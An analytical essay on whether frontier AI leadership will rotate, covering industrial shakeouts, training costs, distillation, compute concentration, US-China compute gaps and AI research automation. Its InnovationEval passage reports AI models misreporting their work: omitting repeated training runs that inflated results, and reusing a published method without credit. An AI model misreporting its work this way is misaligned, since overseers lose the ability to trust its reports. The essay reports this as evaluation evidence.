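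By 1996, when the analysis in Igami and Uetake's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2016) begins, new companies had all but stopped entering the drive industry too. 3.5-inch drives dominated the desktop market, and most makers had settled on the same kind of manufacturing. Over the next 20 years, the number of producers fell from about a dozen to three, and from 2006 to 2015 the top four companies held an average of 91.6% of the market. Mergers caused much of this consolidation. The founder of one drive maker told Igami and Uetake that most mergers were meant to eliminate competitors, since buying them was cheaper than competing with them.

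The technology kept improving rapidly while competitors were disappearing. The amount of data that fitted on a given area of disk went on doubling roughly every 12 months, so manufacturing equipment was out of date within a few quarters. Somebody who looked only at the products would have seen rapid change throughout this period.

Igami and Uetake also estimated that companies' incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three, then levels off or falls, depending on the company and the period. If AI is like disk drives in this respect, three developers would be enough to keep new models coming.

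Christensen built an influential theory of disruption on the early history of disk drives, and *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma* (Nicholas, 2020) surveys the criticism of it. Apart from that criticism, the industry's early turnover was a poor guide to its later turnover. Every established company disappeared over fourteen years, but the industry settled down soon afterwards.

### What separated the cases, and where AI differs

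New kinds of customer seem to have made the biggest difference. Disk-drive leaders kept losing their lead as long as new types of computer created demand for drives that the leaders didn't want to make, and stopped losing it once designs standardised. Similarly, the number of laser producers rose for about 35 years, while different users needed different kinds of laser, then halved in the next ten. In cars and leading-edge chips, buyers mostly wanted better or cheaper versions of the same thing, which favoured companies that could spread the cost of research and factories over the most sales.

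This history is a reason, though not a strong one, to think a later freeze more likely than no freeze, at least for the list of companies that make frontier models. These industries aren't a fair sample, since they are well known partly because they consolidated so dramatically. The two hypotheses also leave out cases like the American car makers, who held their dominance for decades and then lost it.

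AI differs from these industries in that frontier models are general-purpose. The same model can serve programmers, lawyers and people who want to chat, which leaves fewer neglected customers for a newcomer to start with. Still, a cheap open-weight model that runs on a laptop may be the closest equivalent to the small disk drive. It is worse by the leaders' standards but good enough for people who need privacy or low costs.

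Klepper's model assumes that companies keep their existing customers and that growing quickly is expensive. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A business can often switch to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code, which makes a large customer base less of an advantage. But a developer can rent more compute and grow much faster than a car maker that has to build factories, so a company with a clearly better model could take over the market sooner.

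Governments may also interrupt a shakeout. ICLE mentions that the US government has bought a stake in Intel. Governments that see AI as a strategic technology could keep a struggling developer in business the same way, without necessarily giving it any chance of taking the lead.

The timing of a shakeout is harder to judge. The number of car makers took 32 years to fall from its peak to its low point. The disk drive industry took about 20 years to go from a dozen companies to three, and the chip industry took about 13 years to go from 25 to four. If AI becomes transformative within a few years, a shakeout at that speed would barely have begun by then. But AI companies release a new generation of products every few months, faster than car makers did. If the pace of a shakeout depends on the number of product generations, AI could go through one much sooner.

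The largest difference is that AI models already help to develop their successors. Cars didn't help to design later cars, and disk drives and chips helped to design their successors only as parts of the computers that engineers used. Companies could buy those computers regardless of who made the parts, whereas an AI developer can keep its best model to itself. The industrial record therefore provides little evidence about a leader whose own product speeds up its research.

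## Whether rising training costs reduce the number of challengers

The number of companies making leading-edge chips fell to a handful as costs rose. The cost of training a frontier AI model is rising much faster, more than doubling every year. That could leave fewer companies able to challenge the leader, although the cost of matching what the leader could do a year ago is falling just as fast.

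### What a frontier model costs

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated this cost for 45 models, each among the top ten by compute when it was released. They charged each model for the share of the hardware's useful life it used and added the cost of energy. On this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates gave growth of 2.6-fold a year and costs about twice as high.

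Training costs now seem to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the 3.5-fold figure.

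Epoch AI estimates that, in 2023 dollars, the final training run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million and the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost about $500 million. That is roughly a threefold rise each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run to date, and in July 2026 the record was still only about ten times GPT-4's cost. The underlying database covers only some models, so it may well be missing a more expensive run.

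The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues also worked out the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware for experiments and training made up 47–67% of that cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Developers also pay for data, partly by running existing models to generate it.

A whole company spends much more. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s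 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

### The cost of finding out what works

Before a final training run, a developer uses compute to test ideas at small scale, check whether the gains hold up in larger models, generate training data, and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs. Denain and Wu already had an estimate for OpenAI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

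The disclosures don't say what the final runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated that from the number of calculations each released model needed:

cost = (calculations needed ÷ calculations a chip completes per hour) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in the main stage of training and cost $1.50–$3.00 an hour. For example, a run of 10²⁵ calculations, about half as many as GPT-4's, would take roughly 11 million chip-hours at 25% of peak speed and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

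| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These percentages are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

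Even so, all three companies spent far more on working out how to train their models than on the final training runs. A rival that knew exactly how OpenAI had trained its 2024 models could have repeated the final runs for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. The real saving must be smaller, because no rival knows that much, and it would still have to produce training data and get its own systems working.

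If followers skip the failed experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies, with considerable uncertainty about each.

### Fewer challengers and fewer attempts

Rising training costs could slow turnover by forcing developers to stop competing. Grok 4's training run cost more than twice what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year, and about three and a half times what MiniMax spent. OpenAI's 2024 budget would have covered ten such runs, and Anthropic's 2025 budget would have covered eight.

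Rising costs could also limit how many full-scale training runs each remaining developer can make. A company that can afford eight runs might risk one on an unusual architecture, but a company that can afford only one will probably stick to what worked last time, because a failure would cost it most of a year's budget. The leading method could then stop changing while several developers were still competing for first place.

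An illustrative example shows both effects. Suppose sixteen funders can each pay for at least one frontier run today. The richest can pay for sixteen, the next for eight, the third for five, and so on down to the last, which can pay for one. The cost of a run grows 2.4-fold a year, as it has historically, and every budget grows 1.7-fold, which is an invented figure. Relative to budgets, a run then becomes 2.4 / 1.7 = 1.41 times as expensive each year, so its relative cost doubles in

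ln 2 / ln 1.41 ≈ 2 years.

After two years, eight funders can still afford a run, and the richest can afford eight. After four years, both numbers fall to four. After eight years, only one funder can afford a run, and it can afford only one. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year instead, both numbers would halve about every year.

The steady halving depends on how unequal the budgets are. If all sixteen funders were about equally rich, none would drop out at first, and then nearly all would drop out at once.

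The example probably understates today's leaders' ability to pay for frontier runs and overstates everyone else's. By You's figures, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, so both can pay for about as many frontier runs as before. Their revenue has kept up too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Every other company whose main business is developing models was earning less than $1 billion a year, by figures from late 2025 or 2026. Google and Meta can draw on their other businesses, but a new company would have to raise the money from investors.

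Neither costs nor revenue can keep growing at this rate for long. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, and they don't consider that a reasonable forecast. The cost of a frontier run depends on what the richest developers choose to spend, so if their income grows more slowly, the cost will have to as well. The number of challengers could then stop falling while more than one remained.

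Training time also limits the number of attempts. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 40% longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs probably won't be worthwhile. A developer doing one nine-month run at a time would finish four in three years. New leading models can appear much more often because a company can refine the result of one large run several times and release each version.

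### Why catching up gets cheaper

The main reply is that a challenger doesn't have to pay what the leader paid, because chips get cheaper and better methods need less compute to reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how quickly methods improve, which work out to roughly three- to fourfold a year.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they don't all measure the same thing. One measures the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures the price of running a finished model. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms.

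For a follower, the gains may be much larger. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looks only at models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any model before them. It finds that the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year by weighted average and 16-fold by median. The higher figure depends on weights that the analyst chose by judgement. Both figures may also overstate followers' gains, because a model that learns from another model's answers gets some of the benefit of the other's training without using that compute itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the wider literature and finds improvements of several times a year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

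Even the lower estimates give followers a large discount. As an illustration, suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year and chips become 1.49 times as cost-effective. The cost of a fixed capability then falls 4.5-fold a year, while the cost of the leader's newest run rises 3.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 15.6, so a follower aiming for where the leader stood L years ago pays

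leader's current cost / 15.6^L.

If the leader spends $1 billion, matching its level of four months ago costs about $400 million, seven months ago about $200 million, and a year ago about $64 million. A company can therefore stay a year behind on a small fraction of the leader's budget, but its cost rises toward the full $1 billion as the lag L shrinks to zero.

Followers can save even more through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions or tasks. The follower gets examples of good work without having to discover how to train a model that can produce them. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. If each exchange had cost ten cents, which is only a guess, the collection would have cost $1.3 million, or about 1% of MiniMax's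 yearly R&D compute spending.

The evidence about Z.ai is much weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often called itself Claude, but a model could also learn to do that from AI-written text on the web.

Chinese open-weight developers have produced useful models on small budgets. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it attracted enormous attention in January 2025. But they judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

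### Whether followers ever take the lead

No open-weight model had led the ECI by June 2026. R1 came close, ranking second among 105 tracked models (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*). R1 was a reasoning model, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning models four months earlier, so R1 wouldn't have been a change of method even if it had ranked first.

Companies behind the frontier also develop new techniques. In 2024, DeepSeek published a form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) that needs less memory, and Moonshot later used it in Kimi K2. Such work makes the prevailing method cheaper but hasn't yet replaced it. The large shifts to reasoning models and then to agents both started at the frontier companies.

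Anthropic is the best example of a challenger that overtook a richer rival. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and took the lead on the ECI in February 2024. In 2025 it almost certainly still had much less compute than OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Yet by the summer of 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue, helped somewhat by a more generous way of counting sales through cloud companies. Grok 4, by contrast, had the most expensive known training run but never led the index. A challenger therefore doesn't have to outspend everyone, but Anthropic still spent heavily. Its R&D compute budget in 2025 was nearly thirty times MiniMax's.

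A low-cost follower might still catch up by selling its models to fund a frontier training run, but so far the income looks too small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The investor Xie Siyuan told 吕 that users are moving towards mid-range models while profits flow to the top ones, because large companies often prefer the most advanced closed model. If that continues, having the most users won't necessarily give a developer enough income to lead.

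Followers could also slow the leaders by forcing prices down, since the leaders need the revenue. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, and that much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts. 吕 reports that lenders wanted a return of over 10% on one of Anthropic's planned chip purchases. Epoch AI still judged in an August 2026 case study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth.

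If cheap competition cut the leaders' income, frontier spending would grow more slowly and followers could catch up more easily. This is probably the best chance for one of them to take the lead, but the lead might instead go to Google, which has profits from other businesses.

The many developers a few months behind the leader help correct some mistakes. If the leading model has a serious flaw, customers can switch to another and lose only a few months of progress. Switching helps less if the alternative was trained on the flawed model's answers, since distillation can pass on flaws along with abilities. It also remains an option only while followers have access to a model worth copying. If a developer kept its best model for internal use, rivals could not distill it and would have to pay for more of the experiments themselves.

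## Whether concentrated compute fixes who can lead

Followers would need far more compute if they had to run their own experiments. At the end of 2025, there was still plenty of compute that the leading developers weren't using. But their share is growing, and in a few years too little may be left for anyone else to challenge them.

### How much the leaders use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts or generate images.

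Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI works from indirect evidence. For OpenAI, it uses the company's disclosed data centre power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

The number of H100-equivalents that OpenAI could run on 1.9 gigawatts depends on which chips it has. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2.09 kilowatts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The total would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, which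 gives a median of 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. It may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's own chips.

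For Google and Meta, the difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI. The two companies own about a third of the world's total, but they also use it for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents out a lot of it. Epoch AI published these estimates for all five developers in September 2026:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
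|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The last column depends on how many chips were running worldwide. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres take time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the developers' share was 51%. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five used less than half.

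### From 20% to 80%

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's article works out what would happen if two companies that started with 20% of the world's compute kept growing at that faster rate. Their share after t years would be

20% × (4/3)^t.

The share would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably started with slightly less than 20%.

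Newer figures imply a shorter timetable. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate while the two companies' compute kept quadrupling each year, they would hold 40% of it in about a year and a half and 80% in about three years. Chip sales show signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI finds these signs statistically insignificant and suggests that they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

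If Google and Meta still owned a third of the world's compute and used all of it themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic could have at most 67% between them. To reach an 80% share, they would need Google and Meta to rent out a good part of their compute, or other companies to build enough to shrink Google and Meta's share. Google already rents compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year from there would require more than doubling that spending annually. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

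Reaching this ceiling wouldn't stop progress, because constant spending would still add chips each year, the chips would still improve, and developers could train new models with the compute they had. But if supply grew slowly and the leaders already held most of it, a newcomer would have to outbid them for compute, whereas it can expand without taking any from them while supply grows quickly.

### How a share could sustain itself

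A large share of compute could help a company keep that share, because the company can use it to build better models, earn more revenue from them, and buy more compute.

Anthropic went through this loop quickly in 2026. You and Bye report that its annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but that first-quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Anthropic ran short of compute, customers complained about usage limits, and the company then bought more compute. According to Rubio-Licht, it had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute, but still reported a net loss of $23.3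 billion.

Whether reinvesting revenue in compute protects a leader depends on how much of its advantage carries over each round. Suppose one developer has x times as much compute as its rival and earns x^e times as much revenue, and both spend their revenue on more compute. If e is 0.5, a fourfold advantage shrinks to twofold after one round and 1.4-fold after two. If e is 1.2, it grows to 5.3-fold and then 7.4-fold. Both companies may grow quickly in either case, but the leader's relative advantage increases only if e is greater than 1.

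Between the leading developers, e seems to be below 1. OpenAI outspent Anthropic by more than two to one in 2025 and still fell behind it in revenue in 2026. Extra compute has diminishing returns in research because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of its compute advantage. Developers also need compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, so a company whose sales grow quickly may have less left for research until new chips arrive.

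The loop may be stronger against outsiders. If buyers strongly prefer the best models, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in revenue, which would raise e. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and no other company has led the ECI since GPT-4. Compute therefore seems to predict which companies are in the leading group better than it predicts which of them is first.

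Some of that pattern is the effect of success, not its cause. Anthropic first took the lead in early 2024, and at the end of that year it still had only about 209,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half as many as OpenAI. Its compute grew almost sixfold in the following year. A newcomer with an unusually good model might be able to repeat this, but it would face much larger competitors.

### Landlords and tenants

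OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Compute can therefore move quickly from a struggling company to one that is doing well.

In May 2026, compute moved between direct competitors when SpaceX, which had bought xAI three months earlier, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI's May article, the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal also included part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, and the rent could reach $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025.

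The deal relieved Anthropic's compute shortage, but it may also have removed xAI as a challenger. Colossus 1 accounted for about half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain ..." (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). His judgment may be premature, since xAI kept most of Colossus 2 and planned to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By September, however, SpaceX was renting compute to Google as well.

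Renting compute also gives its owner some power over the renter. Elon Musk said SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI engaged in actions that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore have the best model and still lose some of its compute because a competitor's owner judged its AI harmful.

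Developers can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, and the cloud companies have commercial reasons to serve several developers. Amazon, long one of Anthropic's main suppliers, signed a deal with OpenAI in February 2026. Google supplies both developers while its own laboratory competes with them. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Contracts like these make it hard for any single cloud company to decide which developer leads.

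The contracts help a newcomer less, since it has to rent in the same market. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely reason. If the two companies reserve most new capacity years in advance, the rental market could stay busy with very little left for outsiders.

### Investors and regulators

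Investors could interrupt the loop by withdrawing their money. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the cloud companies have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings or raise outside money to keep building at the same rate.

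Construction may continue even if share prices fall. If it stopped, OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed than Google or Meta, and newcomers would be the most exposed. But if the leaders cut their orders after the data centres were built, rents would fall, and a newcomer that found funding could get a lot of compute cheaply. A bust might reopen the competition that way, though probably only after a delay.

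Regulators could also reduce the advantage of having a large share of compute. After safety incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk called for slower frontier development. One option Parrack considers is to cap the compute that developers use for R&D but not the compute they use to serve customers.

The cap's effect on turnover would depend heavily on its design. If every developer had the same cap, the richest could do no more research than any rival able to reach it. Caps proportional to each company's present compute would preserve the existing order. Either kind would need reliable figures on how developers use their compute, which outsiders mostly lack. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that developers publish these figures and includes a snapshot of the company's own.

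### The United States and China

The gap in compute is wider between countries than between the leading American developers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% as many as Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building. They used its type, size and number to estimate how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the servers inside could use. They judged that three of the four suitable buildings were running, partly because the images showed moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. They then used Huawei's chip sales four months earlier to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate ranges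 from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger is growing too slowly to catch up with the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028, about 1.7 times the present figure. The record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the record would more than quadruple by then.

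One site is weak evidence of a whole country's compute, since China could have many medium-sized data centres. The gap in national estimates is smaller but still large. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Chinese developers trail the frontier by only months despite having a small fraction of the compute.

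Parrack considers the objection that China could narrow the gap between individual developers by pooling its compute. On the nine-to-one estimate, China has at most a tenth of the world's compute, about the same share as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the government gave all of China's compute to one developer, that developer could compete with the American leaders on roughly equal terms, but that would leave none for a second developer or the rest of the economy.

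The national gap also depends on political decisions. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia and to have trouble catching up because of American export controls. Memory is one of the main constraints. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Imported chips would help much more. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. By allowing chip exports, officials in Washington could therefore do more to enable a Chinese challenger than Chinese chip makers could for several years.

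### New models, same decision-makers

If OpenAI and Anthropic did reach 80%, they could still release better models every month and keep overtaking each other. The rankings would look much as they do today, and a customer who disliked one company's model could switch to the other's.

A third company that wanted to test its models for longer before release, or to set different limits on what they may do, would struggle to get enough compute to compete. The managers of two companies would make those choices, along with the owners of their data centres and any government willing to overrule them. This could end if a government forced the two companies to give up capacity, or if Google stopped renting to them. Releasing more new models wouldn't end it, because either company could use a new model to correct the mistakes it wanted to correct while keeping any policy that suited them both.

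## How far AI research is automated and whether that speeds progress up

A developer can use its compute to train models, serve customers, and run AI that does its research. AI already does a good part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows yet whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research.

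### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a developer runs many copies of its best model as extra research staff. The copies write code, prepare data and run experiments, and some of what they find goes into the next model. That model does better research, or it costs less to run, so the developer can run more copies on the same chips. Either way, the research staff becomes stronger and finds the next improvements sooner.

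Chips help design their successors too, but Chan and colleagues think AI may take over a much larger share of the work of developing its own. The feedback loop is also faster for software than for hardware, because a developer can use a new model for research almost immediately, while a new chip design has to be manufactured first. If AI compressed years of progress into months this way, without extra hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

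OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a potential AI research staff of about 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people who do research at frontier companies.

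The calculation assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a less favourable case, in which a model has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until they needed less compute to do the same work.

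### How much of the work AI does

At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI's share of code is a poor measure of how far research is automated, because deciding what to build can matter more than writing the code.

A more useful figure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person, and counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

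OpenAI has published two sets of measurements. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a human worked. By October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher. These figures measure activity, so they include any time agents spent on useless experiments.

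The success rates in the second set, from November, are more informative. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

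The agents' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. High-level planning was only a tiny part of their output in the September data. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents lacked research judgement, and credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training.

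### A test of independent discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project, which none of the figures above measure. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

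On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have produced the method by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Warnings that this would inflate the results appear in both models' own records, but Sol's write-up left the repeats out and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The testers therefore had to check everything themselves, and a company that used these models for research would also lose some of the saved labour to checking.

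Knowing about SDPO wasn't enough for the models to match it either. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably come across SDPO in its training data, got the highest score by rebuilding part of it without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when the testers gave it the paper.

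InnovationEval covers one problem and sets a high bar, because people publish the ideas that worked. Plenty of human researchers could use 3,000 hours of chip time without finding anything like SDPO. Still, the test is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team in the summer and autumn of 2026. This is consistent with Anthropic's 26%, since AI can save people a lot of time on projects it could not finish alone.

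### Whether progress has sped up

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It had access to results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

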